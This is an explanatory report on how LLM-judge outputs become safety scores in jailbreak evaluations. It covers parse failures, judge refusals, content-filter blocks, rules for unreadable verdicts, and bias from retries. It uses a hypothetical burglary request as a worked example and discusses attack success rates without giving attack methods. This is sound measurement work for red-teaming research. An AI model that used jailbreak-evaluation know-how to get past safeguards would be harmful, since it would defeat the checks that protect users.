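# Output format reliability and trust in LLM safety verdicts

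## How a judge model's text becomes a safety score

To find out whether a large language model will produce harmful material, researchers send it many harmful requests and count how often it complies. Some requests are plain, and others are jailbreaks, which an attacker has reworded or padded to get past the model's safety training. A single test can produce thousands of responses, too many for people to read at a reasonable cost, so evaluators commonly use a second language model as a judge. The judge receives the request, the response and instructions, and returns a label or a score.

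Published safety claims depend on what the judge writes. *Safety Mid-Training* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes teaching safety to a model before its usual fine-tuning. Its main evidence is the attack success rate, the share of adversarial attempts whose responses the judge labels harmful. The paper defines a safety score as 100% minus that rate. For the model Qwen3-8B, the average attack success rate fell from 25.4% to 4.9%. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged the responses on every benchmark that called for an LLM judge. On those benchmarks, a program must turn GPT-4.1-mini's text into labels before the rate can be calculated.

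Not every judge has this problem. *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) sorts the existing tools into prompted language models, classifiers trained for the task, and older methods such as string matching, which checks the tested model's response for phrases like "I'm sorry". String matching leaves no free text to interpret, whereas a prompted model can write anything. Most of the evidence below concerns prompted models.

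### One judgement from start to finish

In a hypothetical test item, the request asks how to get into a neighbour's house while the neighbour is away. The tested model answers that burglary is a crime, then lists the tools to bring and the order in which to use them.

A program pastes the request and the response into a judge prompt. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) prints its prompts in full, and they are fairly typical. Each contains a task description, the criteria, the output format, and slots for the request and the response. The output format is JSON, a text notation that stores data as named fields. The prompt for harmful behaviour asks for an explanation of at most 50 words and an answer of either "harmful" or "not_harmful". A more detailed version adds rules, including that good intentions do not excuse a response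 containing information someone could misuse. Under that rule, the burglary response is harmful even though it includes a warning.

Whether a label is correct depends on the judge prompt's criteria, and other prompts use different ones. Yang and colleagues collected criteria from published judge prompts and found that some require only that the content be unsafe, while others also require it to address the request in specific detail. Under one of the stricter prompts, the judge should label a response safe if it opens with "Sure" but then delivers nothing harmful. Yang and colleagues prefer the stricter criteria because models under attack often repeat the prompt back or produce incoherent text, and neither helps anyone do harm.

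Suppose the allowed labels here are "safe" and "unsafe". The judge returns:

```
{"explanation": "Warns that burglary is illegal but then lists tools and steps.",
 "label": "unsafe"}
```

The program parses the judge's output, converting the text into fields. It checks the label field against the allowed values and records a 1 for "unsafe" or a 0 for "safe". A verdict is a judge output that the program can map to an allowed label.

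Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the judge as a function J(R; P) that takes a response R and a prompt P and gives 0 or 1. In the simplest case, with one response to each of n requests, the attack success rate is the average:

ASR = (1/n) × Σ J(Rᵢ; Pᵢ)

If the judge labels 30 of 200 responses unsafe, the rate is 15%. Some studies draw many responses to each request and count a success if the judge flags any one of them, which raises the rate a great deal. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that a request with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 attempts. Under that rule, one mistaken "unsafe" is enough to make a request count as a success, while one missing verdict usually changes nothing. With a single response per request, a missing verdict leaves the request with no result.

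### Four ways to lose the verdict

The function J has two possible outputs, and neither means "could not read the answer". The judge might instead have written any of the following four responses for the same burglary item.

| Failure | Judge's text | What a strict parser gets |
|---|---|---|
| Text around the JSON | Here is my assessment: {"explanation": "Lists tools and steps.", "label": "unsafe"} | An error, although the label is there |
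| Label outside the allowed set | {"explanation": "Warns, then lists tools.", "label": "partly_unsafe"} | Valid JSON with a label that has no assigned value |
| Truncation | {"explanation": "Warns that burglary is illegal but then li | Broken JSON and no label |
| Refusal | I'm sorry, but I can't help with that. | No JSON and no judgement |

Whether text around the JSON counts as a failure depends on the parser. A strict parser rejects the whole output, while a more lenient one finds the object inside it. Biskupski and Kleber therefore score "contains valid JSON" and "pure JSON" as separate formats. Malformed output is a completed judge response that the program cannot map to an allowed label, so any figure for it depends partly on the program.

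Judge models sometimes return labels outside the allowed set. When Biskupski and Kleber asked judges whether two statements were "similar" or "not_similar", several models answered "somewhat_similar". That answer may well be reasonable, but the program has no category for it. A label can also fail to match because of its capitalisation. *Structured outputs*, Anthropic's documentation for a format-enforcing feature of its Claude models, warns of this and advises developers to ignore case when comparing labels.

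Truncation happens when the judge's output reaches the request's limit on tokens, the word pieces a model generates one at a time. In the example, the explanation comes before the label, so the label is cut off first. A judge prompt can protect the label by asking for it before the explanation, but then the judge generates the label without first writing out any reasons.

A tested response is an unread case if it gets no verdict, whether for one of these reasons or because the call to the judge failed. Pipelines differ in whether they drop these cases, retry them or give them a default label, and the choice can change the score.

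### The tested model's refusal and the judge's refusal

"Refusal" can refer to either of two models in this chain, and the consequences are close to opposite.

If the tested model had refused the burglary request, the attack would have failed and the judge should have answered "safe". Biskupski and Kleber include this case as a worked example in one of their prompts, where the assistant apologises and declines, and the example verdict is "not_harmful". Human raters also treated refusals as safe in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of safety judges against human labels. They rated responses from 1 to 5, with 1 for an explicit refusal and 3 or higher counted as harmful.

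A refusal by the tested model is often the safe outcome, but not always a meaningful one. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts and found that it included requests for tips on using adult dating apps. Refusing these requests does not make a model safer in a way most people would care about. They note that jailbreak studies mostly equate safety with refusal and that other researchers increasingly question this.

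In a judge refusal, by contrast, the judge or its provider declines the judging task, and the tested response gets no verdict. This can happen because the judge prompt contains a harmful request and possibly a harmful answer, and a model trained to refuse such material may react to it instead of doing the task. Biskupski and Kleber saw occasional refusals, particularly from Llama 3.3 70B. They also had to drop three OpenAI models (o1, o1-mini and o3-mini) because content filters blocked the inputs. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left proprietary models out of its evaluation, in part because submitting harmful queries for judgement often led to account suspensions.

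The tested model and the judge can refuse in identical words, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", but only the tested model's refusal is evidence that it behaved safely. If a parser finds no verdict in the judge's output and falls back on searching for apologies, which it takes to mean "safe", it would record missing verdicts as safe ones. These errors would probably not be random, since judges are presumably most likely to refuse when the response they are judging contains the most harmful content.

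Providers offer some help in telling the cases apart. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, its guide to enforcing output formats, describes a separate field in the reply that marks a refusal. Claude's interface reports a refusal as the reason the model stopped, but the request still returns status code 200, the standard web code for success, so a program that checks only whether the request succeeded will miss the refusal.

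### Four ways to get the label out

Post-hoc parsing extracts the verdict from the judge's free-form text, either by pattern matching or with a second model. A pattern that takes everything between the first and last curly brackets would recover the burglary verdict with the chatty opening, but it would not fix the other three failures.

JSON mode is a provider setting that aims to produce syntactically valid JSON. It does not enforce a schema, which is a machine-readable description of the fields, types and values an output must have. JSON mode would therefore allow the object containing "partly_unsafe", which is valid JSON. OpenAI recommends schema enforcement over JSON mode wherever a model supports it.

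As the judge generates its output, constrained decoding blocks any token that would break a given grammar or schema. If the schema permits only "safe" and "unsafe", the judge cannot output "partly_unsafe" or add a conversational opening.

A forced tool call makes the model answer by filling in the arguments of a named function, such as `record_verdict`, which might take an explanation and a label. Anthropic's developer reference page *Messages* lists a setting that makes Claude use a specific tool, and Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes a further setting that guarantees the arguments match the function's schema.

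Truncation and refusal can still occur with even the strictest of these. Both companies' guides list them as cases where the output may not match the schema, and Anthropic states that a refusal message takes precedence over the schema's constraints. OpenAI also warns that the model always tries to fit the schema and may make things up when the input is unrelated to it. Unless it refuses, a judge allowed only two labels has to pick one even when the response is incoherent, and the label will be readable whether or not the response gave grounds for it.

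### When a readable label is wrong

Evaluators measure a judge's errors by comparing its labels with human labels for the same responses. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, "positive" means a successful attack, so a false positive is a harmless response that the judge labels harmful, and a false negative is a harmful response that the judge labels safe. In a system that blocks content, false positives cause needless blocking and false negatives let real threats through, according to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026). In an evaluation, false positives make the tested model seem more dangerous than it is, or an attack seem more effective, and false negatives make the model seem safer than it is.

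Precision is the share of the judge's "harmful" labels that are right. Recall is the share of truly harmful responses that the judge catches.

In the earlier example, the judge labelled 30 of the 200 responses unsafe. If human readers find 40 harmful responses in the set, including 24 of the judge's 30, precision is 24/30, or 0.80, and recall is 24/40, or 0.60. There are 6 false positives and 16 false negatives. The judge's labels give an attack success rate of 15%, while the true rate is 20%. Many studies combine precision and recall into their harmonic mean, the F1 score, which is about 0.69 here.

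*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects reported rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision. In this example the correction gives 12%, which is further from the true rate than the uncorrected 15%. The method removes false positives but does not add back the harmful responses the judge missed, so it suits a judge whose errors are mostly false positives.

Chouldechova and colleagues give the general relation. If α is the true rate, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless responses that the judge labels harmful, then on average:

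reported ASR = recall × α + false positive rate × (1 − α)

They use it to show how a judge can create a false difference between two models. In their example, both models have a true rate of 0.5 and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but one model scores 0.46 and the other 0.60. These figures imply that the judge has a recall of 0.76 and a false positive rate of 0.16 on the first model's responses, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second's. Something similar happened in an earlier jailbreak study cited by Chouldechova and colleagues. Its judges often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for harm, but rarely made that mistake with other models.

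Precision and recall calculated only from readable verdicts leave out every case without one. A judge can therefore score well on both while refusing to assess the worst responses in the set.

A judge's output can also be perfectly readable while its judgement is doubtful. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a small trial in which a locally run judge assigned several labels to each of 54 items, and a parser validated the labels before they were counted. There were no parse errors or invalid responses. The study still declined to endorse this judge for grading. The judge was one of the three models under test, so it graded 18 of its own answers, and its prompt described the expected behaviour for each item.

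A readable verdict is therefore necessary, but far from sufficient, for trusting a safety score. The remaining questions are how often judges produce a readable verdict, what happens to the score when they do not, and whether forcing them to produce one changes which label they choose.

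## A 2026 screening of 37 judge models for readable verdicts

In March 2026, Biskupski and Kleber published a test of 37 general-purpose chat models as judges. They first checked whether each model could give its verdict in a requested format. Seven models failed, and the other 30 went on to a check of whether their verdicts were right.

This order makes sense because accuracy figures are hard to interpret when verdicts are missing. A low score may reflect poor judgment or good verdicts that the program could not read. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) takes the same view. Its judges graded comment quality, and the share of unreadable JSON depended heavily on the language and the prompt. One large Qwen3 model's output was almost always readable in most settings but often unreadable with a step-by-step reasoning prompt in Greek.

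The models Biskupski and Kleber screened date from 2024 and early 2025, so their failure rates are mostly outdated. Recent safety evaluations report far lower rates. *TAF-MED* (2026) obtained valid verdicts on all 12,000 responses with an enforced schema, and *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) did so on all 72,620 without one. The screening method is less dated, and anyone choosing a judge today could repeat its weaknesses.

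### The four formats and the 90% cutoff

The study tested four output formats, from loose to strict. For each format, the table gives an example of a small error that would make a strict parser fail.

| Format | What the program looks for | A slip that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict at the end | A label as the last thing in the text | A closing remark after the label |
| Verdict in double brackets | A label inside the brackets | A missing bracket |
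| JSON anywhere in the text | One complete JSON object | A missing bracket or quotation mark |
| Pure JSON | JSON from the first character to the last | "Here is my assessment:" |

Plain text is probably the hardest format for a program to read, although it is the easiest for a model to write. Biskupski and Kleber's labels for harmful behaviour are "harmful" and "not_harmful", so a program that searches for "harmful" will find it in both. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small judge models, had the same problem with "correct" and "incorrect". When its parser falls back on searching the text, it has to check that "in" does not come before "correct".

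The reliability of plain-text verdicts can also vary between judges. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), two judges had to answer "A", "B" or "tie" in plain text. About 24% of one judge's outputs were unreadable, compared with roughly none of the other's. The paper attributes the 24% to a bug in how the outputs were generated, and warns that text verdicts will fail for any judge whose responses reach the token limit. A failure rate can therefore depend on the settings of a run as much as on the model.

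Biskupski and Kleber ran their check at a temperature of 0.5. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token, and at 0.5 a judge may format one answer correctly and the next incorrectly. Their appendix gives the success rate for every model in every format, ordered by model size from 135 million parameters up to the large proprietary models. Across the whole study, larger models formatted their outputs more reliably. Models of up to 32 billion parameters had trouble keeping to the format when both the prompt and the material were complex.

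To stay in, a judge had to score 90% on a 15-item check. If each item counts once, a judge that misses one item in a format passes with 93%, and one that misses two fails with 87%. A judge with a long-run rate of 80% correctly formatted answers would still pass about one time in six, and a judge with a rate of 95% would fail about as often. The check will catch a model that cannot produce JSON at all, but it is a poor test of models anywhere near the cutoff.

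### The exception for Gemini 1.5 Pro

Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro tended to omit closing brackets, which would make a strict parser reject an otherwise good verdict. Biskupski and Kleber extended their parser to handle this and kept the model in the study.

Repairing Gemini 1.5 Pro's output is reasonable for someone choosing a judge, because anyone who uses the model can add the same repair, and a missing bracket doesn't affect whether the model can recognise harm. But the repair makes the comparison between models less fair. It fixed a fault noticed in one model, so the pass rate no longer means the same thing for every model. Another model might have invented a field name or put a stray comma in its JSON, and its place in the study would then depend on whether somebody had looked at its failures and written a rule for them. Researchers are presumably more likely to do that for a well-known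 model than for an obscure small one.

The choice of parser can greatly change measured results. Aarnes and Setty (2026), in *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, asked models to label factual claims true or false in JSON. With one of their prompts, a strict parser rejected 58.3% of the outputs, while a relaxed parser, which took the first valid label anywhere in the text, rejected 1.9%. The relaxed parser raised overall measured accuracy from 85.7% to 90.2%, but lowered it from 79.1% to 71.5% on true claims reworded without changing their meaning, because the strict parser had discarded wrong answers. *When the Ruler is Broken* (2026) reports a larger difference, though with only 50 examples and a very small model. The same outputs scored 0% on identifying security threats under a strict parser and 76% under a looser one.

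A parser can also change how models rank. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) found that its original parser would have made Llama 3.3 70B, the best model in the study without examples, look like the worst when given five worked examples. Part of the drop was real, but the part caused by parsing errors was about twice as large.

*A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) offers evidence on the other side. In a test of finding flaws in code, it compared verdicts read by a parser with verdicts that three other models extracted from the same full answers. The median difference in score was only 0.001. However, the parser failed on three output formats, where reading the answers differently moved scores by 0.03 to 0.10. None of these four studies concerns safety judging, but together they suggest that parser leniency matters little for most models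 and a great deal for a few with unusual formatting, which are the same models whose inclusion depends on a format cutoff.

One remedy is to set the rules for reading verdicts before the comparison and apply them to every judge. *SLMJury* uses the same six-step parser for all judges, trying the clearest signs of a verdict first, and tracks undefined verdicts separately. Another remedy is to report two rates. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) reports both how often a judge follows the format strictly and how often its output contains a valid verdict in any recognised form. Gemini 1.5 Pro would have had a low first rate and a high second one, and readers could have decided which mattered to them.

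### A format check without harmful text

The 15 items came from the study's dataset on brand harm, meaning damage to a company's reputation. Biskupski and Kleber chose this material because it was inoffensive. This keeps refusals out of the measurement, which helps when testing whether a model can follow formatting instructions. However, a safety judge has to read a lot of harmful text, and a model may behave differently on that text than on brand complaints.

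The study measured formatting again on all eight datasets, including the harmful ones, but only for the 12 models that were left by then. Most of them formatted about 99% of their outputs correctly. The exceptions were concentrated in the material that matters most for safety. On the jailbreak dataset, with the longest of the three remaining prompts, models of up to 32 billion parameters commonly formatted only 74% to 85% of their outputs correctly. QwQ 32B, an open reasoning model, was affected most, while the proprietary models were not affected. A 90% cutoff on this combination of dataset and prompt would have removed several judges that had passed the original check.

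The dataset had 34 jailbreak items, so those percentages mean that each model lost between five and nine verdicts. Each model judged 534 items under three prompts, for a total of 1,602 judgments, and nine failures are about 0.6% of that total. A model can therefore return readable verdicts 99% of the time overall and still lose a quarter of its jailbreak verdicts under one prompt.

The smaller models may have failed to follow the format because the input was complicated, rather than because it was harmful. Each jailbreak entry contained two question-and-answer pairs, and worked examples made the prompt long. Harmful content better explains the refusals, which came from GPT-4o and the Gemini models as well as Llama 3.3 70B, and were most common with a short, basic prompt. Biskupski and Kleber counted these refusals as format errors, but a more forgiving parser can only help when the model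 has given a verdict in the wrong format.

Content filters caused a bigger loss by excluding o1, o1-mini and o3-mini, which OpenAI offered only through its own interface. The study therefore doesn't show whether these models would have judged well. Its final ranking covers only models that did not refuse the task and were not blocked by filters. The authors conclude that heavily filtered interfaces are unsuitable for judging harmful content.

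Testing a judge on inoffensive items gives almost no warning that it will fail on unsafe ones. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *AfriGuard*, stopped using Claude Fable 5 as a judge after 63% of its judgements on unsafe English prompts failed or were blocked, compared with 3% on safe ones. Filtering did less damage in *RedVox* (2026), where OpenAI's moderation system left about 300 of more than 62,000 items without a judgement. These were spread evenly across models and languages, so they hardly affected the comparison between models. Before committing to a judge, an evaluator can run a few dozen of the worst items through it to see how often it fails.

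### How accurate the remaining judges were

GPT-4o had the highest F1 score under all three final prompts, reaching 0.96 with the longest one. Several open models of 32 billion parameters or more also agreed closely with the human labels, as did the smaller Qwen2.5 14B. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which needed its own parser repair, did worse than the cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash.

Asking for the verdict before the explanation gave slightly worse results on average than asking for the explanation first, especially with smaller models. Having the same model review its first verdict lowered the scores of nearly every combination of model and prompt, and Qwen2.5 7B produced many more badly formatted outputs when it had to review complex items.

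Classifiers trained to detect harmful content avoid much of the formatting problem because they return short, fixed labels. But every specialised judge in the study did worse on average than Qwen2.5 7B, an ordinary chat model of similar size. They could not easily adapt to the study's own criteria. Granite 3 Guardian, IBM's classifier, was the best of them and beat Qwen2.5 7B in four of the six categories it was built for.

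Biskupski and Kleber weighted each judge's average F1 score by its number of usable outputs, so a dataset counts for less if the judge often failed to give a readable verdict on it. This favours a judge that fails most often on the material it scores worst on. Suppose a judge faces 100 mild items and 100 harmful ones. It returns a usable verdict on every mild item, with an F1 of 0.95, but on only 40 of the harmful ones, with an F1 of 0.60. The weighted average is (100 × 0.95 + 40 × 0.60) / 140, or 0.85. If both sets counted equally, the average would be about 0.78, which still leaves out the 60 harmful items with no usable verdict.

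With the final 12 models, which rarely failed, this probably changed little outside the jailbreak set. Aarnes and Setty show how much it can matter when failures are common. On one dataset, an untrained model scored 95.3% on the answers the program could read, slightly above the 93.2% scored by a version fine-tuned for the task. But the untrained model gave no readable answer to 281 of the 750 items. When those were counted as errors, its score fell to 59.6%, while the fine-tuned model's stayed at 93.2%. On a Spanish dataset, the same untrained model failed more often on the hard cases. It gave no readable answer to 76% of claims that had been altered from true to false, against 43% of claims that were false to begin with. Counting every failure as an error is probably too harsh, since some of the lost answers would have been right, but it gives a lower limit to report alongside the higher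 score on readable answers alone.

The 534 items are a small sample for ranking 12 judges, and all are single-turn English conversations with two possible labels. When Biskupski and Kleber repeated every judgement five times at a temperature of 0, agreement between runs never fell below 95.5%. The judges' accuracy is less certain than their consistency, because one person labelled all the items and there is no measure of how often reasonable people would disagree. On the jailbreak set, changing one label would shift a judge's accuracy by about three percentage points. Biskupski and Kleber attribute the few poor explanations they found from GPT-4o and QwQ to the models interpreting the task differently from the annotator.

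## What evaluation pipelines do with verdicts they cannot read

Even a judge that passes a screening may leave some responses without a readable verdict, so the evaluator needs a rule for handling those responses. The pipeline can drop the response, count it as safe or unsafe, mark it as inconclusive, ask the judge again, or send the judge's text to a second model. Some pipelines count an unreadable verdict as a wrong answer, which means "safe" in some evaluations and "unsafe" in others.

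The rule for handling unreadable verdicts can determine which of two models looks safer. Suppose an evaluator collects 1,000 responses each from models A and B. The program can read all of the judge's verdicts on A, and 100 of them are "unsafe", so A's attack success rate is 10%. For B, it can read only 900 verdicts, of which 81 are "unsafe".

| What the program does with B's 100 unread cases | Calculation | B's rate | Model that looks safer |
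|---|---|---|---|
| Drops them | 81 / 900 | 9.0% | B |
| Counts them as safe | 81 / 1,000 | 8.1% | B |
| Counts them as unsafe | 181 / 1,000 | 18.1% | A |

### How far unread cases can move the rate

Let n be the number of responses, u the number the judge labels unsafe, and m the number of unread cases. Assume for now that every readable verdict is right (wrong verdicts need a separate correction). Some unknown number x of the unread responses are unsafe, where x is anything from 0 to m. The true rate is (u + x)/n, so:

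u/n ≤ true rate ≤ (u + m)/n

The two bounds differ by m/n, the share of unread responses. For B, the true rate is between 8.1% and 18.1%. For A, both bounds are 10%.

Dropping the unread cases gives u/(n − m), which always falls within the bounds. It equals the true rate only if the unread responses are unsafe at the same rate as the others, which for B would mean 9 of the 100. That is a reasonable guess if random network faults caused the failures, but a poor one if the judge has more trouble with harmful material.

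B ties with A if only 19 of its 100 unread cases are unsafe. The judge would then have failed on 19 of B's 100 unsafe responses (19%) and 81 of its 900 safe ones (9%). B's lead therefore disappears if the judge fails about twice as often on unsafe responses as on safe ones. The judge that Azime and colleagues abandoned had a far larger imbalance, although they compared unsafe and safe prompts rather than responses.

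Having a person label the 100 unread responses would be more useful than collecting more responses, and would probably take a few hours. With 1,000 responses, the margin of error on A's 10% is about two percentage points either way, so a one-point lead isn't very convincing. Ten times as many responses would cut that margin to about 0.6 points, but if a tenth of B's verdicts were still missing, its bounds would still be ten points apart.

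### A pipeline that counts unreadable verdicts as failures

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, from February 2026, describes in unusual detail how it handles judge output. The study sends a model the same prompt up to 100 times, because a model that refuses once may comply later. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, assigns each response one of five labels. Only "safe_coherent" counts as a success. The other four labels, which cover harmful content, failure to refuse explicitly, gibberish, and harmful gibberish, count as failures.

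The judge prompt demands JSON with a label, a confidence and a short explanation, but the request does not enforce a schema. The program therefore treats the judge's output as free text and works through these steps:

1. It strips any code fences, the rows of backticks that models often put around JSON.
2. It takes the first stretch of text between curly brackets.
3. It parses that text as JSON.
4. It corrects small deviations, such as a field named "classification" instead of "label".
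5. If it still has no label, it searches the text for one of the allowed labels.
6. If that fails too, it records "unknown", which counts as a failure by the tested model.

Because this prompt puts the label first, the text search can still find it in some outputs that are cut off at the judge's 200-token limit.

The text search is also the riskiest step. It can find "harmful" inside "not harmful", or pick up a label that the judge mentioned only to reject it. Confusing "harmful" with "mixed_gibberish_harmful" would do less damage here, since both count as failures.

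If a judge refused without giving a label, the pipeline would record the verdict as "unknown" and count it as a failure by the tested model. This rule is cautious for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release, but in tests of how well an attack works, it overstates the attack's success.

The program recorded "unknown" for none of the 72,620 judgements, so dropping unknowns or counting them as successes would not have changed the results. It counted unknowns only after all the repairs, so the judge's original output may not always have been clean JSON.

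The study's results depended much more on which readable labels counted as failures. At a temperature of 0, Gemma 3N E4B produced harmful content about four times as often as GPT-OSS 20B. Also counting responses that did not explicitly refuse raised the ratio to 11. Adding gibberish, which made up 6% of GPT-OSS's responses, lowered it to 2.5.

### Leaving the case out of the score

Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), leaves unreadable verdicts out of the score. According to UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, Inspect gives these cases the value NaN ("not a number") and excludes them from both the numerator and the denominator. In the policy's worked example, one answer is correct, one is incorrect, one causes a scoring error and one gets an unparsable verdict. Inspect reports an accuracy of 0.5, provided the run continues after the error. The accuracy would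 be 0.25 if both unscored answers were counted as incorrect and 0.75 if both were counted as correct.

By default, an error stops the whole run, so the evaluator will notice it. After an unparsable verdict, the run continues, and the verdict appears only in a count of unscored samples, which the evaluator has to look up and report.

When the tested model's own answer is unreadable because it did not follow the task's required format, Inspect instead marks the answer incorrect and keeps it in the denominator. UK AISI reasons that the judge is part of the measuring instrument, so the judge's failures are not evidence about the tested model.

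Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, make the same distinction in an audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks. They exclude a question if the call to the judge fails or comes back empty, and mark it wrong if the tested model's answer is unreadable. One benchmark, CTI-Bench, originally excluded unreadable answers on a task about the root causes of software flaws. Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions, both correct, so it scored 100.0% under the original rule. Counting every question lowers its score to 0.2%.

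Those two figures are also the upper and lower bounds, since 998 answers were unread. With a standardised prompt, generation settings and method of reading answers, Gemma-4 scored 70.9%. Neither rule had produced a score close to this, because no rule for missing answers can make up for losing nearly all of them. These were the tested model's answers rather than a judge's verdicts, but the same arithmetic applies to unread verdicts.

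A framework's definition of "unreadable" can also change between versions. Inspect's standard judge prompt asks for a final line such as "GRADE: C" for correct or "GRADE: I" for incorrect. According to UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026), Inspect used to score the malformed verdict "GRADE: CI" as correct, but has left it unscored since version 0.3.262, released on 2 September. Inspect also leaves a case unscored when the judge gives a letter that the prompt did not offer. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer* specifies that Inspect will not fall back on an earlier grade in the judge's reasoning, which avoids the main danger of a text search.

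The September release also changed how Inspect combines several judges. Previously the most common grade won, and the order of the judges broke ties. According to UK AISI's *Model Grading*, a grade now needs more than half of the full panel, which includes any judge with no readable grade. In a panel of three with one unreadable grade, the other two must agree or the response is unscored. This seems fairer than letting the order decide, but the excluded responses will tend to be the ones on which judges disagree. An evaluator comparing results from before and after the change may be comparing different sets of responses.

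Averaging repeated runs can hide unreadable verdicts. Inspect can run each test item several times and average the results before it counts unscored samples. If an item is run twice, and one run is correct while the other has no readable verdict, the default average is 1.0, and Inspect reports one scored sample and no unscored ones. The individual runs still record the failure, so counting missing verdicts there avoids the problem.

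Some pipelines exclude verdicts that the program could read. *h4rm3l*, from Stanford AIMS Lab, builds jailbreaks by combining simpler ways of rewriting a request. A GPT-4 classifier labelled each response as a successful attack, a refusal or "UNCLEAR", and the lab dropped "UNCLEAR" and empty verdicts. Unlike an empty verdict, "UNCLEAR" can be informative. Judging by the classifier's explanations, the label covers responses that merely repeat the harmful request.

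A response that only repeats the request gives an attacker nothing new, so dropping it inflates the attack success rate. If 100 attempts produce 30 successes, 60 refusals and 10 repetitions, the rate is 30%, but it rises to 33% when the repetitions are dropped. The lab's table shows a result for every combination of model and harmful request, but each combination apparently covers many different attacks, so the table could look complete even if some verdicts were missing.

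The software company DataRobot's safety benchmark for AI agents scores a safe response 1 and an unsafe one 0, and it also has an "inconclusive" mark. DataRobot's content filter sometimes blocks the call to the judge because the test prompt is adversarial. Scoring such a case 0 would count the agent's response as unsafe even if the agent had refused the request. The inconclusive mark avoids this, but the evaluator still has to decide whether to include inconclusive cases in the rate's denominator. Reporting the number of inconclusive cases beside the rate would let readers calculate its lowest and highest possible values. Judge refusals are worth counting separately.

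### When "wrong" is the wrong label

The AI company Thinking Machines supplies example code for training and evaluating models with its Tinker service. In *tinker_cookbook.exceptions.EvalGradingError*, an unparseable judge response counts as a failure and earns a reward of 0, as does a crash in the test environment. The program keeps the specific error, so an evaluator can separate these cases later.

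Scoring an unreadable verdict as 0 can be strict or lenient, depending on what the evaluation rewards. If a model earns 1 for refusing a harmful request, the 0 counts as unsafe behaviour. If an attack earns 1 for eliciting harmful content, the 0 counts as a failed attack, and the tested model looks safer.

Counting malformed output as wrong makes more sense when the judge is being tested. Wang and Meyerzon (2026), in *How we optimized Dash's relevance judge with DSPy*, describe a judge at Dropbox that rates how relevant a document is to a search query, from 1 to 5. They compare its ratings with human ratings and treat malformed JSON as fully incorrect, because other programs use the ratings and unreadable output can lose examples or make a whole batch fail. In a safety evaluation, the same rule would penalize the tested model for the judge's formatting error.

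The rule also gave Dropbox a reason to fix the formatting. With the original prompt, the small model gemma-3-12b returned malformed output in 358 of 856 cases, or 42%. Wang and Meyerzon then used DSPy, an open-source tool that searches for prompts to improve a chosen score. Malformed outputs fell to 9, about 1%, and the judge's error fell from 46.88 to 17.26 on a scale where 0 is perfect agreement with the human ratings.

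It is unclear how much of that improvement came from better judgement. Wang and Meyerzon do not specify what error a "fully incorrect" output receives. If it is the maximum of 100, malformed outputs would account for about 42 of the original 46.88 points. The average error on readable ratings would have risen from 8.7 to 16.4, perhaps because the newly readable cases were harder to rate. A smaller penalty would give different figures. Reporting the malformed share separately from the error on readable ratings would remove this ambiguity, for safety judges too.

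### How rare unreadable verdicts have become

Recent pipelines with a capable judge and a clear prompt lose almost nothing to bad formatting. Berriche and colleagues made 486,620 judge calls to GPT-5.4 with a prompt that asked for three JSON fields. Rounded to two decimal places, 100.00% of the outputs for 414,520 multiple-choice answers and 99.99% of those for 72,100 open-ended answers were valid JSON. Only a handful of outputs needed more lenient parsing. Every parsed verdict was one of the two allowed labels, and no judge call failed outright.

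Most of that evidence comes from judging answers to cybersecurity quizzes, which contain little to make a judge refuse. The 72,620 judgements in the stress test are closer to safety work, since the prompts covered subjects such as weapons, fraud and child sexual abuse. But the judge was probably given fairly few harmful responses, since at temperature 0 it labelled about 1% of GPT-OSS 20B's responses and about 5% of Gemma's as harmful. The main comparison also used only about 90 prompts, repeated many times. The zero is good evidence that this judge could keep to this format, but weaker evidence that it would judge a new set of successful jailbreaks without refusing.

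These rates also vary widely between judges, as Dropbox's 42% shows. An evaluator can use the bounds to decide how much a failure rate matters. If two models differ by five percentage points and 0.01% or even 3% of each model's verdicts are missing, no rule for unread cases can change the ranking, because the models' bounds do not overlap. If 6% are missing for each, the bounds overlap and the choice of rule can reverse the ranking.

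### Asking the judge again

Retrying is harmless when the failure is unrelated to the content. If a connection drops before the judge answers, calling it again should not change the overall mix of verdicts. The stress test allows retries after network faults and rate limits, but not after parse failures. Inspect likewise follows the provider's retry settings for failed calls and does not automatically retry an unparsable verdict.

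Retrying after an unreadable output can favour one verdict over the other. Suppose a judge would call a borderline response unsafe 60% of the time and safe 40%. Half of its unsafe verdicts are unreadable, because the judge explains them at greater length and gets cut off, and all of its safe verdicts are readable. Each call then has a 30% chance of returning a readable "unsafe", 40% of a readable "safe" and 30% of an unreadable verdict.

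If the program keeps asking until it can read an answer, the chance that it records "unsafe" is:

0.30 / (0.30 + 0.40) = 43%

The judge was more likely to answer "unsafe", but the recorded verdict will usually be "safe". Unless the program saves failed attempts, the log also won't show that a verdict was unreadable, so the evaluator can no longer calculate the bounds. The bias could go the other way if safe verdicts were harder to read.

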